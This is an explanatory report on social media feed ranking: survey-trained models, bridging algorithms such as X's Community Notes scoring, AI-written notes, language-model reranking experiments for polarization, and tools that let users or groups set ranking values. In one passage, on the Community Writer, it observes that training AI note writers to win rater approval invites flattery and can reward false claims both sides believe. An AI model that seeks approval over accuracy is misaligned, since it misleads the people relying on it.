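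Meta asks Facebook users how well a video matches their interests and trains a model on their answers. The model was right for 63 per cent of the videos it identified as a match, compared with 48 per cent for Meta's earlier rules of thumb. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, the new ranking produced 5.4 per cent more high survey ratings and 6.8 per cent fewer low ones. Total engagement also rose by 5.2 per cent, which is more surprising than the better ratings, because the model was trained to find videos that get high ratings.

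These are the companies' own accounts of changes they chose to keep. In each case, both the survey and the business measures supported the change, so adopting it was easy. These accounts provide little evidence of what a company does when users say they would prefer something that makes them come back less often.

### Who answers, and what they say

TikTok found that some users are much more willing than others to answer surveys, and that the two groups differ in how sensitive they are to problems with a video. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether each user would answer, and gave more weight to answers from people who rarely do.

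Suppose TikTok asks 500 keen users and 500 reluctant ones whether they like a video. Of the keen users, 20 per cent answer, and 70 per cent of those like it. Of the reluctant users, 5 per cent answer, and 40 per cent of those like it. In total, 80 of the 125 answers are likes, or 64 per cent. If each keen answer counts five times (1 ÷ 0.20) and each reluctant one twenty times (1 ÷ 0.05), the estimate falls to 55 per cent. This is correct if the users who answered resemble the others in their group.

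The correction helped most in the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. Given one video that a user disliked and one that a user didn't, the uncorrected model predicted a higher chance of dislike for the disliked video 71 per cent of the time, compared with 85.5 per cent for the corrected model. The researchers could test the correction only on people who had answered, so its accuracy for people who never answer is unknown.

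TikTok also rarely has several survey answers from the same person, so the researchers had to use a person's likes, dislikes and reports instead to check whether the model could rank videos for that individual. They had turned to surveys because such behaviour was an incomplete record of what people thought. They also acknowledge that some users may answer at random.

Partnership on AI suggests paying a panel of users to answer survey questions more often, perhaps daily. This would produce more data and show how people's opinions change as the feed adjusts to them, which occasional surveys can't do. It would also introduce its own bias, since people who accept money to answer daily questions may not be typical users.

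More answers wouldn't help if people describe the viewer they would like to be. Someone might say that a lecture was worth their time and a celebrity video wasn't, then skip the next lecture. Researchers often try to avoid this by asking about other people. Participants in the 2024 workshop had seen large differences between asking users whether a post angered them and asking whether it would anger others. People also rate generously. Several participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" was a low bar. YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative option.

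Even when users answer honestly, ranking by what they say they want can have unwelcome effects. In the Twitter audit, this kind of ranking mostly removed tweets from the other political side.

Because wording matters so much, whoever chooses the question has a lot of influence over the result. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. But if a company keeps the question that gives the answer it wanted, the survey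 partly records the company's values, and the objection to the three-step repair applies here too.

A company can also choose the question that best serves its business. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) compared three questions in 18 countries and tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions of who returns |
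|---|---|
| Past behaviour and user details | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| The same, plus a question about how likely the user was to come back for similar posts | 83.0% |

Bakhshi and colleagues used the last question to adjust the ranking on a large social media platform. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large, while reports and "not interested" clicks fell by 1 to 3 per cent. They present the change as bringing the feed closer to users' long-term interests.

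The fall in complaints gives them some support. But the question is about what people expect to do, not whether they approve of it. The party guest with the bowl of potato chips could truthfully say that he was very likely to come back for more. Asking whether something was "worth your time" comes closer to measuring what the user values, but it did not improve the retention forecast. A company that picks its survey by how well it predicts retention will tend to discard questions that could measure something retention doesn't.

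Once survey answers affect the ranking, publishers have a reason to influence them. A random survey is harder to manipulate than likes, because publishers can't choose who receives it. But the feed ranks posts by predicted answers, which the model bases largely on users' behaviour. A publisher who works out which behaviours raise the prediction can encourage them, much as publishers learned to provoke comments on Facebook.

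It is even harder to show that users' lives improve when they rate the posts they see more highly. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2 per cent but did not change well-being.

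Ranking experiments seldom change such broad measures by as much as 0.05 standard deviations, an effect that only very large surveys can detect. Cunningham and colleagues caution against concluding that feeds have no effect on well-being, partly because these experiments miss changes in what publishers produce. Narrower goals have been more achievable. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising people's general well-being was very difficult.

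## Ranking for agreement across political groups

Ranking by survey answers can make political feeds more one-sided, because it shows each user more of what they approve of. Bridging instead ranks content higher when people who usually disagree both approve of it.

Suppose 90 per cent of left-leaning users and 10 per cent of right-leaning users approve of one post, while 50 per cent of each side approve of another. If the two sides are the same size, both posts average 50 per cent approval, and a feed that counted approvals would rank them equally. A bridging feed could instead multiply the two sides' approval rates, which would give the divisive post a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the other a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

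Designers can also score each post by the lower of the two shares, which sometimes gives a different order. Under multiplication, a third post with 90 per cent approval on one side and 30 per cent on the other would rank above the post with 50 per cent on each side (0.27 against 0.25), because high approval on one side partly makes up for low approval on the other. Under the lower-share score, the third post would rank below it (0.3 against 0.5).

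### How Community Notes chooses a note

X uses bridging to choose which corrections to show, not to order its feed. In Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

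*Birdwatch* (2022) describes the original algorithm, which predicts the rating that each person would give each note:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is, apart from the effects of leniency and viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

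The software finds the values that best reproduce everyone's past ratings, so raters who tend to agree about notes get similar viewpoint numbers. Raters are not asked about their politics, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that, in practice, negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive numbers to right-leaning raters.

Only *i*ₙ determines what happens to the note. X shows the note under the post if *i*ₙ is 0.40 or above and labels it not helpful if *i*ₙ is −0.08 or below. A note with a value in between needs more ratings and stays hidden from ordinary users.

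The table gives an invented example in which 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate three notes as helpful or not helpful. The left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and the right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. μ is 0.2, and all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0).

| Note | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | All raters: helpful | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
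| A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.30 | −0.40 | Hidden |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Shown |
| C | 100% | 40% | 94% | 0.50 | −0.30 | Shown |

Note A would beat note B in a simple vote because most of the raters are on the left. The algorithm attributes much of note A's support to the raters' viewpoint and keeps the note hidden.

Note C gets the same score as note B, although most right-leaning raters rejected it. In this simple version, *i*ₙ depends on the average of the two sides' approval, not on the product. The real algorithm gives notes like C lower scores because it also penalises large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that the penalty on *i*ₙ is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03). The algorithm therefore tends to attribute ratings to viewpoint when either could explain them.

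Outsiders can check these decisions much better than they can check X's feed, because X publishes the ratings as well as the code. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as the live system for 99.7 per cent of notes.

### Speed, coverage and effect

Notes appear to work once people can see them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Another estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average and roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete them. A third judged 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate.

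However, these benefits are limited to posts that get a note, and most proposed notes never appear. A note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of being shown. Even among human-written notes that have that many ratings or have already received a verdict, X shows only 10.4 per cent.

X has tried to increase the supply by letting AI systems write notes since September 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at the company SpaceXAI, built the most productive of these systems, the Community Writer. It works in four steps:

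1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, based on such things as how fast they are spreading and whether the author's earlier posts received notes.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research the post and draft notes. SpaceXAI has trained one of them on Community Notes data.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, or whose sources don't support them.
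4. After publication, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes X showed, while using 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings. Its successful notes appeared on roughly 130 posts a day. The number of notes shown each day, including those written by people and by AI, rose by 86 per cent in the year after X admitted AI writers.

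Among posts with a helpful note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw no need to write an alternative. But the figure doesn't show that these posts would otherwise have had no note, because volunteers have less reason to write a note when they find a good AI draft.

AI writers can start only when a post enters one of the feeds that X provides for them, which happens after users request a note or question the post in some other way. The typical post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed, though a tenth of posts entered within nine minutes. In the smallest feed, which requires the most user requests, the typical post was about ten hours old on entry. The largest feed also missed about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote successful notes.

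These are the company's own figures, but Li and Bakker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested an AI writer independently. Between November 2025 and January 2026 their system published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The comparison was biased against the AI notes, because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score through the algorithm's penalty.

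Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. When they used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher on helpfulness but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display.

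The Community Writer's developers train it to write what raters will approve of, which brings back a problem familiar from chat assistants. Winning approval through flattery is harder with both sides than with one, but approval from both still doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a false claim that both sides believe could earn a high score.

### Asking a language model to judge posts

Community Notes has to wait for ratings, and a new post has none. As soon as a post appears, a language model can estimate how hostile it is, or how each political group would react to it.

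Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server. The software picked out political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight things:

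- hostility towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for political violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- unwillingness to associate with the other side
- biased judgements of politically charged facts

The software flagged any post with at least four of these. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The reordered feed appeared within about three seconds of a participant opening X.

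The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension altered feeds only during the last seven days. For one group, it moved flagged posts far down the feed. For another, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group.

Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, at about 2 degrees either way. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

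Switching whole feeds between ranked and chronological order did not change affective polarization in the X and Meta experiments. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they had most reason to suspect of affecting it, which may explain why they found an effect. Their preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though the study could have missed a small change.

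Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. A user who kept scrolling would eventually reach the hostile posts. The study tested only committed Democrats and Republicans who saw a fair amount of politics on X. It measured their feelings the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

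### Five new rankings on three platforms

A much larger experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, invited researchers to propose feed rankings that might improve relations between political groups. Expert judges helped choose three, and the organisers added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankings or to a control group with ordinary feeds. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, X and Reddit.

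The two rankings that the organisers added use a set of classifiers from Jigsaw, the Google unit that also built the toxicity detector, and Jigsaw partly funded them. The simpler version, Uprank Bridging, orders posts by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other version also subtracts points for hostility:

score = average of the six qualities − ½ × manipulative language − ½ × toxicity

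"Manipulative language" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combination of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The researchers had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance classifier when they found it mostly rewarded long comments.

Diverse Approval comes closest to the definition of bridging given at the start. A language model predicted how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The software replaced all posts about politics and social issues with posts that had a predicted score of at least 3 for both. It ranked these replacements by the lower of their two scores and gave priority to the highest.

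The table shows changes relative to the control group. The polarization index combines warmth towards each party with how comfortable people are having friends from it. The experience index covers whether people learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or saw things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
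|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 (not significant) | −0.025 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved hostile ones down | −0.042 | −0.016 (not significant) | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 (not significant) | −0.064 | +0.36 |
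| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both sides should like | −0.011 (not significant) | −0.010 (not significant) | −0.51 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| All five together | | −0.027 | −0.038 | +0.32 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced the overall polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant change with a confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.05. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, normally about 40 degrees, shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which fell just short of statistical significance.

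Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1, but Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In the larger experiment, about half the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

Of the five versions, only Add News and the one that demoted hostile posts had significant effects individually. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, and its users spent less time on X. The researchers hadn't systematically checked whether the language model behind Diverse Approval correctly predicted what each party would like, so its poor result may be due to bad predictions rather than a flaw in bridging. The differences between the five are also small compared with their margins of error. Still, the experiment supports demoting hostility and adding reliable news more than it supports ranking by agreement.

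Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32. Participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in the browser, so these changes amount to 7 to 11 per cent. The rise on X matters for the business argument because it suggests that X's own ranking didn't maximise the time people spent there.

Users reported a slightly worse experience, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow, and bad news or a challenge to one's beliefs can be unpleasant. Add News also didn't measurably improve users' knowledge of the news.

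The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance and reported significant changes in three: polarization, time spent, and experience, which they had originally listed as two outcomes. They found no significant overall change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or political knowledge. A secondary measure, general trust in other people, improved slightly.

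### Who stayed in the experiment

About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. Of these, 5,700 answered the survey before the November election and 3,739 answered the last one in January. The researchers had hoped for up to 12,000 final answers.

People dropped out at similar rates whether or not their feeds were altered, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between the groups. It did make the result less precise, and the people who stayed may differ from those who left. About 62 per cent of the sample leaned Democratic.

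The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects. For the same reason, the sample included only people who did at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, and they may not be typical. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the changes began, the reduction in polarization was about half as large and no longer significant.

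The surveys also cover less than the full six months. The two Jigsaw rankings started in early September and the other three in October, so participants had seen altered feeds for about three to four months by the last survey. Stray and colleagues expect the effects to continue for as long as a ranking runs, because users generally adjust to a new ranking within about three months. They did not measure what happens after a ranking stops.

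### Whether a degree or two matters

A change of 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale is small. Stray and colleagues cite a review that found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees from other ways of reducing polarization, but mostly from single sessions whose effects may fade and which would be hard to repeat for a whole country. A company, by contrast, can apply a ranking to all its users at once and leave it running. Stray and colleagues also point out that affective polarization in the United States has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year, so a 1.5-degree reduction would reverse about two and a half years of that increase.

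The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. It would also apply on phones, users who became less polarised would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and publishers would have less reason to write them. The last effect is plausible because parties and publishers reportedly changed their posts after 2018 to suit Facebook's new ranking. But politicians and publishers might instead learn to imitate the posts that classifiers score highly, for example by adding a personal story to an attack. The experiment changed too few feeds to test either possibility.

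Affective polarization is also a proxy. People worry about it largely because they expect it to lead to violence or weaken democracy, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers find little evidence of such a link. In their own experiment, feelings towards the parties changed but support for violence did not. This result is not evidence that the new feeds made democracy safer, though friendlier feelings may be worth having anyway.

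### Conflict that people have good reason to express

Bridging could also hide justified criticism. If a politician has taken bribes and their supporters refuse to believe it, a post with the evidence will score badly with them, so ranking by agreement would protect the politician. Community Notes has the same weakness, because an accurate note stays hidden if too many people on one side reject it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that the way X combines ratings determines which contributors shape public discussion.

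Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or impose consensus. They draw on conflict resolution and on a school of democratic theory that sees open disagreement as healthy. Piccardi and colleagues' method fits this aim fairly well. Their software didn't require anyone to agree with a post, and it moved a post only if it showed four of the eight signs, so it would usually leave ordinary criticism of a party where it was.

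The reply is weaker for some individual measures. One of Piccardi's eight signs is opposition to bipartisan cooperation, which is sometimes a reasonable political position. Jigsaw's definition of moral outrage includes anger at people who seem to have violated the writer's ethical values, which describes many protests against real injustice. In the version that demoted hostile posts, outrage had a small weight, a third of the weight on compassion. A calmly written accusation would therefore rank higher than an angry one, even if both were true. Some people would consider that an improvement, but it disadvantages those with the most to be angry about.

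### Which divisions count

Any system that rewards agreement between groups needs a way to define the groups. Suppose that 90 per cent of landlords and 10 per cent of tenants approve of a post about rents, and that each political party has equal numbers of landlords and tenants. Half of each party then approves. If the feed scores posts by multiplying the groups' approval rates, this post scores 0.25 when the groups are parties and 0.09 when they are landlords and tenants.

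Community Notes partly avoids this choice by finding the main division in people's ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that the method needs only votes, so X's staff don't have to decide who counts as left or right. But they do decide how many divisions the algorithm can recognise, which is currently one. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps to one to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones) and expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, a note that divides people by religion or nationality can be treated as having broad agreement if those divisions don't match the main one.

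Piccardi's and Stray's teams studied Americans during a presidential election, so Democrats and Republicans were the obvious groups to choose. Piccardi and colleagues also defend their choice of eight signs by citing earlier research that had identified them as threats to democracy for both parties, and their ranking had similar effects on both. Those similar effects are good evidence that the ranking didn't favour one party's supporters, but they can't establish that hostility between the parties deserves more attention than, for example, hostility towards immigrants. The researchers made that judgement in these experiments, and a company that adopted their rankings would be making it for everyone who uses its feed.

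## Letting users and the public say what a system should do

A company still chooses the questions when it surveys its users, and the groups when it rewards agreement between them. People can say what they want more directly by adjusting their own feeds, designing a rule together, or helping to write the principles for a chat assistant. Stray and colleagues favour such methods because recommenders cause the most problems when users can only scroll or let the next video play. Search engines have fewer of these problems because users enter what they want.

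### Buttons for unwanted posts

The oldest control is a button marked "not interested" or similar. X multiplies the predicted chance of a "not interested" click by −43.2 and adds the result to the post's score, so a 0.7 per cent chance is enough to cancel 0.30 points from other actions. But a click doesn't reveal whether the user objected to the subject, the author or the tone, so the model may show less of the wrong thing.

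*Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 audit of YouTube by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, is probably the largest independent test of such buttons. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. Mozilla tested four controls, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" and removing a video from the watch history. For a comparison group, the extension's button sent YouTube no signal.

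On YouTube, clicking "dislike" prevented 12 per cent of unwanted recommendations compared with sending no signal, and "not interested" prevented 11 per cent, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. Removing a video from the history prevented 29 per cent, and blocking the channel 43 per cent. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This reply is partly reasonable, because Mozilla counted similar videos as unwanted, and someone who rejects one cooking video may still want others.

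Another audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), reached a much more favourable result. It used programs that posed as users. Each program watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly used a single control to try to get rid of that topic. Clicking "not interested" removed an average of 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the home page, but no control had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

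The two results may differ because the programs were more persistent and consistent than people are. In a survey of 300 American adults for the same study, 44 per cent did not know that the "not interested" button existed. A control that needs many clicks to take effect will do little for most users, even if it works as designed. TikTok users have complained about its button too, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites reports that the button fails to stop similar, potentially harmful videos from appearing.

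### Asking for a feed in words

Language models let users say what they want instead of rejecting one post at a time. In December 2025 Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which shows users their predicted interests in short videos and lets them type in other topics. Threads, also owned by Meta, followed in early 2026 with "Dear Algo". A user writes a public post beginning with those words, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. YouTube has tested a home page that users can steer with written requests.

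Bluesky, a smaller network, goes further by letting anyone build a complete feed and share it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues report in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) that users can choose from tens of thousands of these feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Bluesky had about 40 million registered accounts by late 2025, so a feed with 40,000 users would reach about one account in a thousand.

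Popowski and colleagues think that custom feeds are not more widespread partly because people struggle to describe what they want. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm or politics they would accept. The researchers therefore built an interviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which asks one question at a time in three stages:

1. It asks what the feed is for, such as learning something or relaxing.
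2. It asks which topics belong in the feed, and tests the boundaries with examples.
3. It asks about other qualities of a post, such as its tone and level of detail.

After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The software then writes a full description of the feed, which the user can correct. One participant asked for news about "my community". The interviewer asked where that was, and the final description specified north-east Ohio.

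The system turns the description into a ranking in two steps. First, the language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant or that the user has ruled out. It then scores each remaining post from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the description, and the software sorts the posts by score. In a news feed, for example, a factual summary with a link to a reputable source might score 0.8 or more, while a bare headline might score 0.1. When the researchers combined the two steps, posts on forbidden topics sometimes scored well because they had other qualities the user liked.

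To test the interview, Popowski and colleagues asked 400 Americans to describe a feed in their own words. Half then did the interview. The other half wrote a second description and were told to consider the same things the interviewer would have asked about. The software built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 downloaded Bluesky posts. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each of their two feeds, without being told which was which, and then compared the feeds.

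| How participants made the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

A second attempt without an interview helped very little. In the comparison group, which used written instructions, the second feed led by 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, compared with 19 points after the interview. Participants also liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50 per cent in their first feeds, and disliked 22 per cent instead of 28 per cent.

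Still, three in ten people preferred the feed they had described without help. Some found the interview feed repetitive. In other cases, the interview produced a description so detailed that few posts matched it. One participant wanted posts about Star Wars and got more of them from the feed they had described on their own, because the extra preferences from the interview diluted the main one.

The interview may also have shaped the preferences it was meant to uncover. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them, and those who had been interviewed rated both feeds lower. Popowski and colleagues think the questions made these participants more demanding. They accept that people form some preferences during the conversation, and recommend presenting suggestions as provisional.

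The experiment compared one custom feed with another, so it doesn't show that people would prefer either to the feed they normally use. Participants received $11 for a single session of about 40 minutes, so the experiment also didn't test whether people would sit through an interview unpaid or still like the resulting feed a month later.

### Choosing from a library of values

Choosing from a list takes users less effort than writing out what they want. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets people reorder their X feed by choosing from 78 values, such as wisdom, humour, equality and tolerance.

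The researchers started with 145 values from six earlier lists, some from psychology and others from research on social media. They kept those that a language model could recognise in a single post, and merged values that usually appeared together. They left out "diversity of content" because it depends on the whole feed, so users can't use the library to ask for variety.

When the user opens X, the extension collects about 70 posts from the normal feed. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), and the user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. The score is:

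score = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + …

where each *w* is a weight and each *r* is a rating. Suppose a user gives humour a weight of 1, wisdom 0.5 and spam −1. A very funny post (2) with some signs of spam (1) and no wisdom scores 2 − 1 = 1. A post that is mildly funny (1) and mildly wise (1) scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and ranks higher. In X's own formula, by contrast, the company sets the weights.

On a sample of 12 values, the language model agreed 81 per cent of the time with the average of five human raters about whether a value was present. Its ratings were closer to that average than a typical rater's were.

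Kolluri and colleagues gave 44 people the full library and 213 people one of the six original lists, and let them adjust their feeds for ten minutes. Those with the full library often used more specific values. People with the shorter list that included "equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among people with the full library, perhaps because the latter used values such as compassion and broad-mindedness instead. In 61.5 per cent of cases, fewer than half of the participants used a given value, so a short list would have omitted things that mattered to some of them.

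The most popular choices included knowledge, usefulness and wisdom. People may want these, or may like to think they do. Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether users would return to engagement ranking after a while. The participants were also paid to explore the controls, and those with the full library set weights for almost half of the 78 values on average. Few people are likely to do that in ordinary use of X.

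Both systems could serve a user's wishes at other people's expense. Values correlate with political views, so Kolluri and colleagues warn that people may build a "values-based filter bubble" in which they see only posts that suit their ideology. Popowski and colleagues worry that some users would block all news, or make a public feed that gathers posts by vulnerable people and directs harassers to them. A platform could refuse such requests, but it would then decide which wishes to follow.

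The platform also controls which posts these tools can use. Alexandria works only in a desktop browser and can reorder only the posts that X has already selected. Even if a user gives wisdom the highest possible weight, Alexandria can rank only 70 posts that X chose for other reasons. Bluesky gives outside developers access to all public posts, which is why Popowski and colleagues used it. On most other networks, users can steer their feeds only as far as the company allows, though they may also have a legal right to a feed without profiling.

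### Designing a rule as a group

Personal settings don't help when one decision affects several people with conflicting interests. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. The charity's dispatchers chose which organisation received each donation. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the poorest neighbourhoods may get less. A fifth of the organisations were receiving 70 per cent of the donations.

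Over a year, the researchers worked with employees, donors, volunteers and staff of the receiving organisations. In earlier interviews, they had identified eight factors that these people thought relevant, including travel time, local poverty and how recently an organisation had received food. Each participant chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The software used those choices to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor.

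Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule, awarding points for each factor. They later saw this rule alongside the model learned from their choices, compared how well each predicted their answers to 50 new questions, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 who got this far picked the learned model. One participant rejected it even though it had predicted 90 per cent of his answers, compared with 76 per cent for his own rule. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

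When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points, while A gets 2 and C gets 1.

| Option | First voter's points | Second voter's points | Total |
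|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B wins because both voters find it acceptable. But the rule can't resolve every conflict. If three equally sized groups rank politics, family news and sport in a cycle, as in the earlier example, all three options get the same score.

The result also depends on how much each vote counts. All but one participant thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's employees, 24 per cent to receiving organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. If the first voter in the table represented all the employees and the second all the volunteers, A would get 92 points (2 × 46) and B would get 84 (46 + 2 × 19), so A would win.

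Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule on 1,760 past donations. The table compares its results with the dispatchers' decisions. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
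| Median poverty rate in the neighbourhoods served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The combined rule was fairer without requiring longer drives. Dispatchers had spread food unevenly without meaning to, because they tended to remember organisations they had used recently. Almost any systematic rule might therefore have spread it more evenly. The researchers compared their rule with the dispatchers' choices and with random selection, but not with a rule written by experts alone. The test therefore shows that a rule designed by the group could work well, but not that the group's involvement made it better. The test was also a simulation, and the researchers had not yet tried the system in daily use.

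Participants said that being involved made them trust the rule more. It also corrected employees' assumption that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, when some cared as much about need. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its employees gave little weight to poverty.

The people who ate the food had no vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought them too unfamiliar with how deliveries worked. Staff at the receiving organisations spoke for them instead. The participants had answered an email, and all but one were white. Only 15 of the initial 23 completed every individual session. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely, but a process that takes several hours favours people with time to spare.

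How people were asked also affected their answers. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a scoring rule, but when she chose between pairs of recipients, she thought of her daily work and favoured short journeys. She eventually picked the model based on her pairwise choices as more realistic. Neither model obviously represents her true view, and the charity's clients might have preferred the scoring rule.

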